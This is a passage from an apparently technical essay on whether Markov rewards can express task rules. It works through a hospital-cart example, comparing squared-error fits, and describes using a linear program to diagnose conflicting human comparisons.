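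The Markov reward that fits a task best can be less useful than one that fits it worse. If each round trip of the cart scores 1 for obeying the separate-routes rule and 0 for breaking it, the Markov reward with the smallest squared error assigns 0.5 to every trip. Its average squared error is 0.25, but it gives the cart no guidance. Another reward assigns 1 to lift out and ramp back, 0.5 to the forbidden trips, and 0 to ramp out and lift back. Its average squared error is larger, 0.375, but its optimal policy always obeys the rule. A designer who knows that a task is inexpressible may therefore do better to pick a convention than to look for the best fit.

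### Whether expressivity is the bottleneck

There is a good case that limited expressivity rarely matters in practice. Every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward, and a designer often needs only one good policy. In the boat race, the repetitive reasoning and the chopping task, a suitable reward existed, but the designers or their language model chose a wrong one. More expressive languages don't prevent such mistakes. For example, Ambadkar and colleagues set out to repair temporal formulas that were too coarse.

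However, the first argument only shows that a reward exists. To reward the actions of a good policy, the designer must already know that policy, whereas people use reward learning because they can judge behavior but cannot write it down. If their judgments favor two conventions equally, as in the round-trip example, a Markov reward model won't assign either a higher reward and may learn nothing.

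Rankings matter too, because training often stops short of the optimum and circumstances change, as when repairs closed the hospital's ramp. The hospital could write a new reward for the repair period, but only if someone noticed the problem in time. Limited expressivity is therefore a minor concern for a hand-written reward in a stable, well-understood environment, but a more serious one for rewards learned from judgments of whole runs, rules that demand consistency, and agents that will work under changing conditions.

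A designer can often find out which error has occurred. In a small environment, the linear program for trajectory orderings shows whether any Markov reward fits people's comparisons. If one does, the error lies in the choice of reward or in what people were asked. If none does, the certificate of failure identifies a few conflicting comparisons, which the designer can ask people about again. A conflict caused by a careless answer will usually disappear, while one caused by a rule like separate routes will return every time.
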